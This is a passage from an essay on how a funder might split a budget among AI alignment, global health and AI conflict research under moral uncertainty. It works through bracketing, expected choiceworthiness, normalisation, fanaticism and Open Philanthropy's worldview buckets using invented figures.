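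The argument has less force on the present-generation view, because trustees who hold that view can judge a malaria grant by the lives it saves within a few years. It applies fully to the upside-focused and suffering-focused views, because both depend on the far future. Uncertainty about unknown consequences could therefore shift money towards global health even if the trustees' credences stayed the same.

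### Setting aside what nobody can judge

Many people think we should judge the effects we can judge and leave out the rest. *Bracketing Cluelessness* (Kollin, Clifton and colleagues, 2025) develops this idea into a theory. In its main example, adapted from Mogensen, a donor chooses between a charity that grants wishes to critically ill children and one that provides bed nets. The wish is worth 1 to one child, and the nets are worth 10 to another. Future generations gain 50 if the world's resources last and lose 100 if they run out. The chance of running out is 30% if she pays for the wish, but anywhere from 30% to 80% if she pays for the nets, since more people may survive to use the resources.

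The wish has a total expected value of 6, and the nets have one between −60 and 15, so the donor can't tell which is better overall. Under bracketing, she sets aside future generations, because she doesn't know which choice is better for them. That leaves the two children, and the nets' 10 is more than the wish's 1, so she should pay for the nets.

The theory has two versions, which can favour different options. Suppose option A gives 1 to Ann and 10 to either Ben or Carl, while option B gives Ann nothing and 20 to whichever man would have missed out under A. Nobody has any idea which man that is. Bottom-up bracketing compares the options for one person at a time. It sets aside Ben and Carl, because for each of them it is unclear which option is better, and it favours A because A is better for Ann. But B gives 20 in total and A gives 11, whoever benefits. Top-down bracketing avoids this mistake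 by using the largest groups for which the comparison is clear. Here that is all three people together, so it favours B. Kollin and colleagues prefer the top-down version for this reason.

Both versions can rank options in a circle, with A above B, B above C and C above A. Critics argue that someone with such rankings could accept a series of trades that each look acceptable but together leave them worse off than at the start. Kollin and colleagues extend the theory to sequences of choices in a way that prevents this, though they are not confident that theirs is the best extension.

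Kollin and colleagues argue that bracketing favours near-term causes, because we usually know less about distant effects. Greaves and MacAskill, who defend giving priority to the far future, had considered this kind of objection. They doubted that any reasonable range of probabilities includes one on which work to reduce AI risk saves only 10 lives per $1 million. Kollin and colleagues call this doubt unjustified. They cite Friederich, who points out that cutting nuclear arsenals might weaken deterrence, and that drawing attention to catastrophic risks might show malicious people how to cause harm.

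The effect of bracketing depends on the trustees' range for *q*. With a range of 50% to 85%, conflict research is clearly better than alignment on the suffering-focused view, so top-down bracketing doesn't change that verdict. If the range includes 44%, the trustees may have to set aside the future beings whose suffering was the reason for the grant. A suffering-focused trustee would then focus on severe suffering that exists today. She might still count a conflict that could kill people now alive, but by the trustees' figures malaria prevention does far more for those people.

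Kollin and colleagues also suggest that bracketing could apply to uncertainty between moral theories. The trustees would then set aside any view on which they couldn't compare the options, and follow the remaining views. In this example, that would end funding for conflict research, since neither of the other two views ranks it first.

### What makes an intervention robust

A funder who doesn't want to suspend judgment altogether can look for grants that depend less on unknown factors. For DiGiovanni, in *Outcome robustness and implementation robustness* (2025), a memo published by CLR, an intervention is robust if the case for its doing more good than harm doesn't depend on factors that are unusually hard to estimate. He credits the framework to Leskelä and distinguishes two requirements:

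- Outcome robustness means that changing the target in the intended direction would be good overall.
- Implementation robustness means that the intervention would actually change the target in that direction, without changing anything else enough to outweigh the benefit.

Work to keep AI under control could fail either requirement. It fails outcome robustness if we can't tell whether a future in which humans colonise space would be better than one in which misaligned AI does. It fails implementation robustness if it makes AI companies complacent or raises the risk of another catastrophe, such as a war between great powers using new weapons. DiGiovanni warns that people easily check one requirement and forget the other.

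By the two tests, a conflict research project can be robust on one view and not on another. Making failed negotiations less destructive seems a good target on all three views. Making AI systems better at reaching agreements is a good target on the suffering-focused view but a doubtful one on the others, since the agreements may exclude people. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Research* page describes SPIs as an "unusually robust" way to prevent catastrophic conflict. That claim is more convincing for outcomes than for implementation, which requires that AIs adopt the SPI correctly and that the grant not take too much work away from alignment.

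In its *Annual Review & Fundraiser 2025*, CLR reported that it better understood when promoting SPIs might undermine them. It also described tools for judging whether its own projects would reduce s-risks or make things worse, and planned more work in 2026 on backfire risks and on signs that it is time to intervene. Much of this research is not public, so a large donor should ask to see it.

### Does research keep options open?

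Supporters could reply that doubt about whether conflict research helps or harms is a reason to do research, because research can show which it does without committing anyone to act on the findings. Suppose the trustees have a $10 million suffering-focused bucket and can spend $1 million of it on a study that would show for certain whether conflict research helps. Each remaining million would then score 150 in conflict research if it helps, or 10 in alignment if it doesn't.

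| *q* | Fund conflict research now | Study first | Study first, if it has an even chance of finding the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 1,000 | 1,098 | 999 |
| 50% | 250 | 720 | 472.5 |

The study is most valuable when the trustees are least sure. If they are 80% confident, an even chance of an answer does not justify the cost, but if they are 50% confident, it easily does.

Studies might not be able to show whether the research would help or harm. Nobody has seen a serious conflict between powerful AI systems, and experiments can test side effects more easily than long-run results. Some research would also be hard to reverse, such as published work on binding threats. Saving the money avoids that danger, but it could mean missing the period before early AI systems make commitments that rule out safe Pareto improvements (SPIs). The case for studying the question first is therefore strongest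 for private tests and independent reviews that could be finished before a larger grant.

Bracketing may undervalue even these. Kollin and colleagues admit that their approach may not always recommend gathering information when this seems intuitively necessary.

### Should one view have a veto?

Suppose the trustees accept the last row of the first table, where each $1 million of conflict research takes $600,000 of work away from alignment. On the upside-focused view, $10 million of conflict research then scores −300, as bad as losing $3 million of alignment work. Trustees who hold that view might ask for the power to block the grant. They could argue that it would set back their own priority, which is worse than spending money on something they consider useless. Their view also has five times the credence of the suffering-focused one.

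The relative size of the losses is a reason not to block the conflict research grant. If the trustees divided the $100 million by credence, with $50 million for alignment, $40 million for global health and $10 million for conflict research, the −300 from conflict research would reduce the upside-focused total by about 6%. Blocking the grant and spending the $10 million on alignment would reduce the suffering-focused total by 57%, from 1,480 to 640.

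A veto would also give trustees a reason to exaggerate. If conflict research is vetoed, a suffering-focused bucket goes to alignment, its second choice. On the upside-focused view, $10 million scores 1,000 in alignment but 300 in conflict research, assuming the research causes no loss to alignment. An upside-focused trustee would therefore gain from calling the research harmful even if she thought it was mildly helpful.

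The other trustees would want the same power. A present-generation trustee could block the grant because it scores −7. A suffering-focused trustee who feared what humans might do in space could block funding for alignment, the largest item in the budget.

Compensation protects the objectors with a smaller loss on the suffering-focused view than a veto. If the suffering-focused bucket spent $7.4 million on conflict research and $2.6 million on alignment, the combination would do no net harm on either of the other views. It would score about 722 on the suffering-focused view, compared with 940 for conflict research alone and 100 under a veto. The trustees could also require the grantee to recruit mainly from outside alignment. If each $1 million took no more than $250,000 of work away from alignment, the grant would not score below zero on any view.

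Blocking a grant is easier to defend in two situations. If the range for *q* includes 44%, the suffering-focused view doesn't clearly favor conflict research over alignment, so a trustee who holds that view can't claim a definite loss from the veto. And if the feared harm is irreversible, such as publishing a new way to make threats binding, extra money for alignment may not make up for it. In that case, the objecting trustees could reasonably insist on independent review before publication.

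## Putting all worldviews on one scale, or following the likeliest one

Even if the trustees conclude that conflict research probably does more good than harm, they still need a rule that turns credences and scores into grants. Two well-known rules each produce a single ranking of causes for the whole foundation. One follows the most credible view and ignores the others. The other puts every view on a common scale and averages the scores.

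### Following the likeliest view

The simpler rule is known as My Favourite Theory. *In defence of my favourite theory* (Gustafsson and Torpman, 2014) argues that a conscientious person should choose an option that the most credible moral theory permits. The trustees have 50% credence in the upside-focused view, so under this rule they would spend all $100 million on alignment. Conflict research would get nothing, and neither would global health, although the trustees have 40% credence in the view that ranks it first.

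The rule is attractive because nobody has to compare an amount of good on one view with an amount on another. The trustees need only one column of their table. Gustafsson and Torpman also argue that the rule leads to consistent choices over time, and that its main rivals either don't or need a non-arbitrary way to compare theories.

One objection, from *Metanormative Methods*, a guide to decision rules by the research group Rethink Priorities, is that uncertainty makes almost no difference, because a funder with 51% credence in a view acts exactly like one who is certain of it. A small change in credences can also have a huge effect. Before one trustee moved towards the upside-focused view, the present-generation view had 50% and the upside-focused view 40%, so the rule would have put the whole $100 million into global health.

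The result also depends on how finely the trustees divide the views. If they split the upside-focused view into two versions with 25% each, because its supporters disagree about how fast AI should develop, the present-generation view becomes the likeliest. All the money then goes to global health, even though the trustees still place half their credence in views that favour alignment.

Gustafsson and Torpman respond with a rule for counting theories. Two versions are the same theory only if you are certain you will never face a choice on which they differ. MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord (2020), in *Moral Uncertainty*, reply that on this rule almost everyone has a tiny credence in their favourite theory. Suppose Tracy has 2% credence in utilitarianism and 1% in each of 98 versions of prioritarianism, which differ only in how much extra weight they give to benefits for people who are badly off.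 Tracy's favourite theory is utilitarianism, so on Gustafsson and Torpman's view she should follow it even when all 98 versions of prioritarianism favour a different option.

Gustafsson (2022), in *Second Thoughts About My Favourite Theory*, isn't persuaded by this example. He thinks anyone who finds the result absurd may be assuming that the 98 versions belong together. If they do, there is a non-arbitrary way to group theories, and Tracy can use it. But he now rejects My Favourite Theory for another reason, which his paper explains using a choice between two theories.

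The problem can arise for any foundation that expects to learn something. Suppose a foundation is split evenly between two views and is about to read a paper that will raise its credence in one of them to 60%. It will then choose between a bold grant, which scores 5 on the newly favoured view and 1 on the other, and a compromise grant, which scores 4 on both. My Favourite Theory always selects the bold grant. If the first view is correct, the paper has a 60% chance of supporting it and a 40% chance of supporting the rival, so the bold grant scores 3.4 on average (60% of 5 plus 40% of 1). The average is the same if the second view is correct. The foundation therefore knows before reading the paper that planning on the compromise, which scores 4, would be better whichever view is right.

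Conflict research gets nothing under the rule partly because the trustees assume that alignment research has constant returns. Rethink Priorities notes that a funder following one theory will still spread money across projects if returns diminish. If the value of extra alignment work fell below 30 on the upside-focused view, the next dollar would go to conflict research, which is that view's second choice.

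### Taking a weighted average

MacAskill and colleagues defend the main alternative, maximising expected choiceworthiness. The choiceworthiness of an option on a moral view is the strength of the reasons that view gives for choosing it. The expected choiceworthiness of option *A* is the average across views, weighted by credence:

*EC(A) = p₁ × CW₁(A) + p₂ × CW₂(A) + … + pₙ × CWₙ(A)*

Here *p₁* is the credence in the first view and *CW₁(A)* is how choiceworthy *A* is on that view. The trustees should choose the option with the highest total. If they treat 100 points as the same amount of good on every view, each cause gets the following.

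| | Upside-focused view (50%) | Present-generation view (40%) | Suffering-focused view (10%) | Expected choiceworthiness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment | 50 | 8 | 1 | 59 |
| Global health | 0.5 | 40 | 0.1 | 40.6 |
| Conflict research | 15 | 2 | 10 | 27 |

Alignment has the highest average, and since it has no funding limit within the budget, it gets all $100 million. In this case averaging leads to the same grants as My Favourite Theory. If returns to alignment fell, the next dollar would go to global health rather than conflict research.

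One argument for averaging is that stakes matter as well as probabilities. In an example from MacAskill and colleagues, Susan is evenly split on whether chimpanzees' welfare matters. One of her options is permissible if it doesn't matter and extremely wrong if it does, a second is the reverse, and a third is slightly wrong either way. The third seems the sensible choice, like drug A for the physician Jill, but a rule that follows a single theory can never recommend it, because each theory ranks another option higher.

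They also argue that doubt about values should work like doubt about facts, because people often can't tell which kind they have. Suppose Sophie is sure that she shouldn't eat an animal if it is a person, but unsure whether chickens are persons. She doesn't know whether her doubt is about what chickens can experience or about what makes something a person. If the two kinds of doubt called for different rules, she might have to find out which kind she had before deciding whether to eat chicken. This argument suits philanthropy well because a worldview mixes moral and factual assumptions.

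MacAskill and colleagues defend assigning probabilities to moral theories by comparing them with mathematical claims. A basic moral truth presumably couldn't have been otherwise, and neither could the thousandth digit of π. But someone who hasn't worked out that digit should be willing to pay up to 10 cents for a bet that pays $1 if it is a 7.

The weak point is the assumption about the 100 points, because the trustees chose their scores only to compare causes within a column. If the stakes on the suffering-focused view are *k* times as large, alignment scores 58 + *k* and conflict research scores 17 + 10*k*. The two are equal when *k* is about 4.6. If *k* is higher, conflict research gets its full $10 million and alignment gets the other $90 million, but if *k* is lower, conflict research gets nothing.

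### Is there a fact about the multiplier?

The trustees could agree on every probability, credence and score in the table and still disagree about whether *k* is 4 or 5. They couldn't settle this by studying the suffering-focused view more closely, because multiplying all its scores by the same positive number doesn't change what it implies. On that view, conflict research would still rank first and still be ten times as good as alignment.

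Gustafsson compares the problem to currencies, because having credence in two theories doesn't commit anyone to an exchange rate between their units. His example is total utilitarianism, which aims at the greatest sum of wellbeing, and average utilitarianism, which aims at the highest average. If one unit of average wellbeing is worth one unit of total wellbeing, the average view has almost no influence on most choices. A different rate would help, but he thinks any other rate is arbitrary and even less plausible.

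Open Philanthropy ran into this problem in 2018, when it considered how to weigh chickens against humans. Suppose a funder is evenly split between a view on which a chicken counts 1% as much as a human and a view on which chickens count for nothing. If the funder treats the value of a human as fixed, a chicken is worth 0.5% of a human on average, so one human is worth 200 chickens. If the funder treats the value of a chicken as fixed, a human is worth 100 chickens on the first view and an astronomical number on the second. If that number is a billion, a human is worth about 500 million chickens on average.

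Open Philanthropy also considered a hypothetical case in which $1 improves 1,000 years of chicken life and $500 improves one year of human life. With the same credences, the first method makes the chicken grant 2,500 times as good as the human one, and the second makes the human grant about 1,000 times as good as the chicken one. Open Philanthropy found it more natural to hold the value of a human fixed, because more seems to be at stake in the world if animals matter, but it had no principle to justify the choice.

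The upside-focused and suffering-focused views seem easier to compare, since both judge actions by happiness and suffering. Rethink Priorities suggests that it may be possible to put closely related views like these on a common scale. But the trustees can reverse their result in the same way. Suppose the suffering-focused view gives suffering 100 times the weight of happiness, a flourishing future would contain a million units of happiness, and a disastrous one would contain a million units of suffering. On the trustees' earlier estimates, $1 million of alignment research has a one in 100 million chance of saving the flourishing future, and $1 million of conflict research has a one in a billion chance of preventing the disastrous one.

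If a unit of happiness has the same value on both views, a unit of suffering matters 100 times as much on the suffering-focused view as on the other. Then *k* is 10, and conflict research beats alignment by 117 to 68. If a unit of suffering is equally bad on both views, happiness is worth only a hundredth as much on the suffering-focused view. Then *k* is 0.1, and alignment wins by 58.1 to 18. A supporter of conflict research would presumably choose the first comparison, but a critic could say that the suffering-focused view differs mainly in caring less about happiness.

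If the trustees give each comparison equal credence, the result depends on which scale they hold fixed. With the upside-focused scale fixed, the suffering-focused stakes average 5.05 times the upside-focused ones (the mean of 10 and 0.1), which is just enough to fund conflict research. If the trustees fix the suffering-focused scale instead, the upside-focused stakes average 5.05 times the suffering-focused ones, and conflict research gets nothing.

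MacAskill and colleagues are more optimistic. They argue that comparisons between theories are often meaningful and that there is a universal scale of choiceworthiness. They sometimes use intuitions about cases to find an exchange rate. For example, Peter Singer argues that people in rich countries must give much of their income to the poor. MacAskill and colleagues use an estimate that saving a child's life through a malaria charity cost about $3,200. They think it would be clearly wrong to refuse to pay $3,200 for a one in ten chance of saving a drowning child, but are much less sure if the chance is one in a hundred. They infer that the stakes if Singer is right are at least ten times, and perhaps less than a hundred times, the stakes if he is wrong. Someone with at least 10% credence in his view should then give, and someone with less than 1% may keep the money.

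The trustees could try the same with conflict research. On their figures, *k* exceeds 4.6 if a future of extreme suffering is more than about 46 times as bad on the suffering-focused view as losing a flourishing future is on the upside-focused view. Intuitions about drowning children rest on ordinary moral experience. Nobody has comparable experience with whole futures, so intuitions about this comparison deserve much less trust.

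Expected choiceworthiness has another problem that no exchange rate would solve. Some people hold the present-generation view because they distrust conclusions based on rough estimates of remote events, and this method evaluates their distrust by multiplying such estimates. Open Philanthropy thought this begged the question against them, which was one reason it preferred separate worldview buckets.

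### Setting the scale by a formula

If theories don't come with an exchange rate, the trustees can use a normalisation formula, which gives each view equal influence before the credences are applied. One method, equal range, makes the gap between the best and worst options the same size on every view. If the worst option on each view scores 0 and the best scores 100, the credence-weighted averages are 57.2 for alignment, 40 for global health and 24.6 for conflict research.

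Equal range ignores how much better a view's best option is than its worst. Suppose that, on the suffering-focused view, conflict research scored 10,000, alignment 10 and global health 1. After normalisation, conflict research would still score 100 and the other two almost nothing, so conflict research's average would stay at 24.6. A view with 10% credence can never add more than 10 points to an option's average, however large the stakes.

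Another method scales the views' scores to have equal variance. A view's variance is the average squared distance of its scores from their mean, so it depends on all the scores, not just the highest and lowest. MacAskill and colleagues favour this method for theories that can't be compared directly. With only three causes, it makes little difference here, since it sets *k* at about 0.93.

With a longer list of options, equalising variance can greatly help a view on which one option stands out. Suppose the trustees compare 100 projects. On the upside-focused view, half score 100 and half score 0. On the suffering-focused view, one conflict project scores 100 and the other 99 score 0. Equalising the views' ranges leaves these scores unchanged. Equalising their variances multiplies the suffering-focused scores by about five, because that view rates almost all the projects the same and so has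 a low variance. The conflict project's weighted score rises from 10 points to about 50, as many as the upside-focused view gives each of its favoured projects.

The results of both methods depend on which options are on the list. Suppose someone proposes a badly run project on dangerous viruses. It scores −400 on the upside-focused and present-generation views, because it could kill billions of people, but 1 on the suffering-focused view, because it would hardly affect the risk of extreme suffering. No trustee would fund it. The table shows the averages under equal range with and without this project.

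| Options on the list | Alignment | Global health | Conflict research |
|---|---|---|---|
| The three causes | 57.2 | 40.0 | 24.6 |
| The three causes and the virus project | 84.5 | 80.1 | 85.4 |

The extra option widens the range on two views, which shrinks the differences between the other causes there. Conflict research now comes first and gets $10 million. Equal variance has a similar weakness. Merely listing conflict research twice would lower *k* from 0.93 to about 0.77.

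To prevent this, the trustees might normalise over every possible option instead of only the ones they have. Gustafsson points out that some theories have no best possible option. Under total utilitarianism, for example, there could always be more happiness. MacAskill and colleagues avoid the problem by weighting each possible option by the probability a person would have given it before having any evidence. Gustafsson finds it implausible that what someone should do now depends on such prior beliefs.

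Normalising over the available options also fails his earlier test. With only two options, equal range and equal variance both mean following the more credible view, so they would choose the bold grant each time, although the foundation expects the compromise to do better whichever view is right.

### When a tiny credence takes the whole budget

A scale that reflects the full stakes on each view creates the opposite problem. Suppose a trustee is 99.9% sure of the present-generation view and has 0.1% credence in the upside-focused view. She values future and present lives equally and thinks a flourishing future would contain 100 trillion lives. On the upside-focused view, $1 million of alignment research saves a million lives on average, whereas on the present-generation view $1 million of malaria prevention saves 200. Averaged over both views, alignment saves about 1,040 lives and malaria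 prevention about 210. By this average, she should give everything to alignment, even though she is almost certain that the view behind that choice is wrong.

This is the form fanaticism takes under moral uncertainty. Funding conflict research because *k* is 5 wouldn't be fanatical, since a 10% credence isn't tiny and a multiplier of 5 isn't enormous. If the trustees had only 0.1% credence in the suffering-focused view and divided the rest in the same proportions as before, *k* would have to exceed about 500 for conflict research to be funded first. On a strict version of the view, extreme suffering is infinitely worse than anything else, so any credence above zero would be enough. Conflict research would then get $10 million, and alignment would get the rest because it ranks second on the strict view. The other views would matter only in a tie.

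Some philosophers accept fanaticism because it follows from a series of plausible steps. A 99% chance of saving a million people seems better than certainly saving a thousand, and a 98% chance of saving a billion seems better still. If each step multiplies the probability by 0.99 and makes the prize vastly larger, the chance of success after 1,000 steps is about one in 23,000. If each step is an improvement, the last gamble must be better than certainly saving a thousand people. Someone who rejects this conclusion has to say at which step a slight loss of probability becomes too great for any prize to offset, or deny that a chain of improvements always ends in something better.

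An opponent can reply that the conclusion is harder to believe than any of the steps. A practical objection to applying the argument to moral views is that nobody can distinguish a credence of 1 in 23,000 from a credence of 1 in a billion. Rethink Priorities imagines a theory on which cutting down a tree is as wrong as killing many people. A funder who acts on tiny credences might have to protect trees before funding anything else. Supporters of conflict research therefore can't rely on fanaticism, since it could also justify moving their money to a cause favored by a stranger view with larger stakes.

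The usual way to avoid fanaticism is to limit how good or bad an option can be. MacAskill and colleagues note that this makes decisions depend strangely on facts about the past and leads to bizarre recommendations near the limit. They mainly argue that fanaticism is also a problem for ordinary uncertainty about facts, so whatever solves it there will probably solve it for moral uncertainty. That may be right, but nobody has found such a solution yet, so it can't help a foundation that has to allocate its money this year.

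They also offer two replies specific to moral uncertainty. One is to treat an absolute theory as a ranking that doesn't measure how much better one option is than another. The trustees could then use the Borda rule, which scores each option on each view by the number of options it beats minus the number that beat it. Weighted by credence, alignment scores 1, global health −0.4 and conflict research −0.6. The strict view's infinite stakes then have no effect, but neither does the size of the differences between options on any other view.

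The other reply is to question the exchange rate. Suppose Doug has a little credence in an absolute theory, on which avoiding a lie is infinitely more important than saving a life. If he assumes that saving a life matters equally on this theory and on utilitarianism, lying is infinitely bad and he must never do it. But he could assume that a lie is equally bad on both, in which case saving a life matters infinitesimally on the absolute theory. MacAskill and colleagues find the first comparison more natural but suggest that Doug should give the second some credence. In their example, he should lie to save lives as long as his credence in the second is at least a 99th of his credence in the absolute theory.

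The reply helps the trustees less. Suppose they give some of their 50% credence in the upside-focused view to a scale on which a flourishing future matters as much as preventing extreme suffering does on the strict view. Both views then have a best option worth 100 at the highest level of importance. With 10% credence in the strict view, alignment beats conflict research only if the trustees give this scale more than about 13 of the 50 percentage points. They have no evidence favoring 5 points over 20, so whether the strict view should direct the first $10 million depends on another guess about how to compare theories.

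## Splitting the budget into worldview buckets

The trustees can avoid comparing amounts of good across moral views by dividing the money into worldview buckets and comparing projects only within each bucket. If they size the buckets by credence, $50 million goes to alignment, $40 million to global health and $10 million to AI conflict research. Multiplying every suffering-focused score by a thousand would not change these amounts, because the trustees only compare those scores with one another.

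The difficult judgments are now how many buckets to have and how much money to put in each. Small changes to either can decide whether conflict research gets $10 million or nothing.

### Why a funder would divide its money

Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient Giving, was already dividing its money between worldviews in 2016. *Worldview Diversification (2016)*, an essay by its co-founder Karnofsky, gives the reasons. The essay first compares malaria prevention with campaigns to free hens from cages. By the estimates of the time, malaria prevention cost about $100 per year of human life saved, and the campaigns cost about one cent for the equivalent of a year of hen life. If a hen's year counts as much as a human's, the campaigns do 10,000 times as much good per dollar. If a human's year counts 100 times as much as a hen's, the campaigns still do 100 times as much good per dollar. If hens don't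 count at all, the campaigns are worthless. Few moral weights make the two causes come out nearly equal, so a funder that settles on one weight will usually put everything into one cause.

Karnofsky also put numbers on the argument from diminishing returns, guessing that in causes such as farm animal welfare, ten times the money might do only twice the good. Suppose a funder has ten worldviews, and a tenth of the budget does 5 units of good under the best one and 1 unit under each of the others. Putting the whole budget into the best one yields 10 units, and dividing it equally yields 14. On these figures, concentrating the money is better only if the best worldview is more than nine times as good as each of the others. Karnofsky accepted that his argument fails when one worldview is better by orders of magnitude.

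His other main argument does not need a common scale. He imagines people with incompatible values making an agreement before any of them knows who will become rich. They might agree that whoever does will support each person's favourite cause until returns there fall sharply. He estimates that the rich person would do about half as much good by her own standards as she otherwise could, while the others would gain far more than they could achieve alone. Good Ventures' *Dividing Our Money Between Causes* compares this to friends who buy lottery tickets and agree beforehand to share the winnings.

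The agreement suits a small field such as conflict research, since supporting it until returns fall costs only $10 million. But the argument works only if the suffering-focused view is one of the parties, and the trustees can't use an imagined negotiation to decide which views to include.

Karnofsky had not yet worked out how large each share should be. At the time, Open Philanthropy funded each cause until returns seemed to fall steeply or the money seemed likely to do more good elsewhere, and it roughly compared grants with giving cash to very poor people.

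### Sizing the buckets

In January 2018, Open Philanthropy published a more detailed plan. The simplest version gives every worldview the same amount, which Open Philanthropy called "blunt and unprincipled" but found a useful starting point. In *Holden Karnofsky Fireside Chat (2018)*, an interview with MacAskill, Karnofsky described starting with an even split between two buckets and then adding money to the one he took more seriously. The trustees go further and divide the whole budget among worldviews in proportion to their credence in each.

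Open Philanthropy also wanted the split to reflect how much is at stake on each view. Suppose a funder has 80% credence in one worldview and 20% in another, but the second offers opportunities 1,000 times as good if it is right. Open Philanthropy saw a case for giving the second view more than 20%. It expected to compromise by giving such views extra money without letting them dominate the budget. This adjustment requires comparing units of value across worldviews, which buckets otherwise avoid, although a mistake in the comparison now does less damage.

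Adjusting the buckets for stakes can only reduce the grant to conflict research, because the field can use only $10 million and the unadjusted suffering-focused bucket already provides that. Suppose the trustees multiply each credence by the stakes on that view, convert the results to shares, and set each bucket halfway between that share and the plain credence. If the stakes on the suffering-focused view are five times as large as on the others, its bucket grows from $10 million to about $23 million, and the extra $13 million goes to alignment, the view's second choice. If the stakes are a tenth as large, the bucket shrinks to about $5.5 million and conflict research loses nearly half its money. Equal buckets would not help the field either, since it could still use only $10 million of a $33 million suffering-focused bucket.

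### Practical buckets and a separate bar for each

Some of the money in the 2018 plan had practical purposes that did not follow from any worldview. Open Philanthropy expected to recommend at least $50 million a year for policy work and at least $50 million a year for scientific research over the following five years or more.

Open Philanthropy also planned to reserve about 10% of its money for what it called straightforward charity, meaning grants that plainly help people in need without relying on speculative reasoning. In practice, this meant following GiveWell's recommendations. The 10% was a minimum, so it would add money only if the other buckets gave such charities less than that. Half of the 10% would go out as a fixed percentage of each year's giving. The other half could be saved for an especially good year or spent early, and GiveWell chose to spend it fairly quickly. After some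 rounding and smoothing, this led to a $75 million grant to GiveWell's top charities for 2017.

The plan was to put the largest share, probably at least half of all available money, into long-termist buckets. It gave no percentage for animal welfare, and it warned that all the figures could easily change.

The invented foundation would not need a minimum for straightforward charity, because $40 million already goes to global health. But any money the trustees set aside before the split reduces every bucket. If they reserved $10 million for a general science programme and split the remaining $90 million by credence, the suffering-focused bucket would fall to $9 million, and so would the grant for conflict research.

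Each bucket also has its own bar for grants. Funders often ask whether a proposal is better than the least valuable grant they would otherwise make, which Open Philanthropy calls the last dollar. Before 2018, it compared all grants with giving cash to poor households through the charity GiveDirectly. That comparison makes little sense for a grant meant to prevent human extinction. In the interview, Karnofsky described a rough substitute for the long-termist bucket, based on research into developing vaccines and treatments faster during a pandemic. His team thought this work could use more than $10 billion, at an average cost of about $245 trillion per extinction prevented. Karnofsky called the estimate a guess and thought most long-termist grants could beat it.

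The trustees' suffering-focused bucket would fund any conflict project that scored above 10, the score for alignment. The upside-focused bucket has a bar of 100, so it would not fund a typical conflict project.

Open Philanthropy expected to change its budgets gradually, because charities need to plan and specialist staff take years to learn a field. Conflict research has only a handful of researchers, so $10 million arriving at once could lead to bad hires, and the field could collapse if the money stopped after a year. The trustees could commit the $10 million now and pay it out over five or ten years.

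### Deals between buckets

The least familiar part of the 2018 plan is the idea of deals between worldviews. The funder imagines each bucket as a separate person with their own goals, who might agree to give up money in some circumstances in return for more in others. For example, the long-termist and near-termist buckets might agree that long-termist causes will get extra money if the risk of civilisation collapsing within a century turns out to be above some level, and near-termist causes will get extra money if it is below another level. Both might prefer this to a fixed split, since each gets more in the situation where money does the most good by its standards.

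A fairness agreement applies such a deal retrospectively. By 2018, Open Philanthropy already had views about the risks from AI and pandemics, so the two sides could no longer bet on them. The funder can still ask what the two sides would have agreed to before anyone had studied these risks, and divide the money accordingly. If the long-termist opportunities turned out better than expected, the long-termist buckets get more. Open Philanthropy thought they probably had, because few other funders were working to prevent global catastrophes and advanced AI might arrive soon.

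Suppose the trustees had only 5% credence in the suffering-focused view and 55% in the upside-focused view. The suffering-focused bucket would then be $5 million, half of what conflict research could use. Advocates of the two views might have agreed beforehand that if one side found a small, neglected field it rated ten times as good as its next option, the other would help fill that field's funding gap. Under this agreement, $5 million would move from alignment to conflict research. The whole budget would then do 6% less good by the upside-focused view's scores and 41% more by the suffering-focused view's scores.

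An upside-focused trustee could reply that she would never have signed such a deal with a view she gave 5%, or that she would have asked for something in return. She could also call conflict research a disappointing discovery because nobody has shown that it works. Nobody wrote down their expectations before learning about the field, so the trustees have no record for checking whether it is better than expected. Open Philanthropy was unsure how to identify such agreements.

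It also considered giving more to worldviews that other philanthropists neglect. If 99% of the world's philanthropy followed one of two equally appealing worldviews, fairness might require a funder to favour the other. This would help conflict research, which attracts little money, though the effect depends on what other funders give.

### From the 2018 plan to the current statement

In *Our Progress in 2017 and Plans for 2018*, Coefficient Giving expected the work on dividing money between causes to take many years. About a year later, Open Philanthropy planned a "worldview investigations" team to document and debate the contestable views behind its priorities.

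Coefficient Giving's current statement is simpler than the 2018 plan. It bases the split on overall credibility, without a precise formula or percentages, and does not mention fairness agreements, outlier opportunities or a minimum for straightforward charity. This may be partly because Coefficient Giving now advises many donors, who can support one of its funds instead of asking for a division across all of them.

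Coefficient Giving may still use some of the older ideas internally, but the trustees can't cite its current practice to support a detailed formula.

### One long-term bucket or two

Open Philanthropy's 2018 plan had no separate bucket for preventing extreme suffering. If the trustees followed it, they would combine the upside-focused and suffering-focused views into one bucket of $60 million.

They then need a standard for choosing grants inside the merged bucket. One option, an average weighted by credence, is fairly generous to the minority view. The upside-focused view supplies 50 of the bucket's 60 percentage points, so it gets five sixths of the weight. Alignment scores 85 (five sixths of 100 plus one sixth of 10), and conflict research scores about 42 (five sixths of 30 plus one sixth of 100). If there is no limit on how much money alignment can use, it gets the whole $60 million.

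If *x* is the score of conflict research on the upside-focused view, the field gets money from the merged bucket only when

*(5/6)x + (1/6) × 100 > 85*

which means that *x* has to exceed 82. The trustees put it at 30. They would have to decide that conflict research is about 2.7 times as effective as they thought, relative to alignment, before it received anything. Above that point it would receive its full $10 million.

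Open Philanthropy's standard for long-termist grants was stricter, because it was close to the standard of the upside-focused view. A programme officer who used that standard would fund conflict research first only if the research scored above 100.

The table shows how the grant for conflict research depends on the credence in the suffering-focused view. The combined credence in the two long-term views stays at 60%, and all the scores stay the same.

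| Credence in the suffering-focused view | Separate suffering-focused bucket | Merged long-term bucket |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | $1 million | Nothing |
| 5% | $5 million | Nothing |
| 10% | $10 million | Nothing |
| 20% | $10 million | Nothing |
| 27% | $10 million | $10 million |

With separate buckets, each extra percentage point of credence in the suffering-focused view adds $1 million to the field's funding, until the field has all it can use. With a merged bucket, credence makes no difference until it passes about 26%, and then the field gets everything it can use. A foundation that merged the views would therefore give the field the same amount whether its trustees had 20% credence in the suffering-focused view or none.

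Merging long-term buckets lets a funder employ fewer specialists and avoid paying two teams to assess nearly the same projects. But the trustees' two long-term views differ only over the first $10 million, so they could get most of the savings by keeping that sum separate and having one team spend the alignment money for both.

### Could outlier opportunities rescue the field?

The 2018 plan contains another way for a neglected view to receive funding. Under the outlier opportunities principle, a funder should take an unusual opportunity to do a huge amount of good according to one worldview, even if it means giving up a modest and common amount of good according to another. The principle applies when the funder finds both worldviews highly plausible and is deeply uncertain between them.

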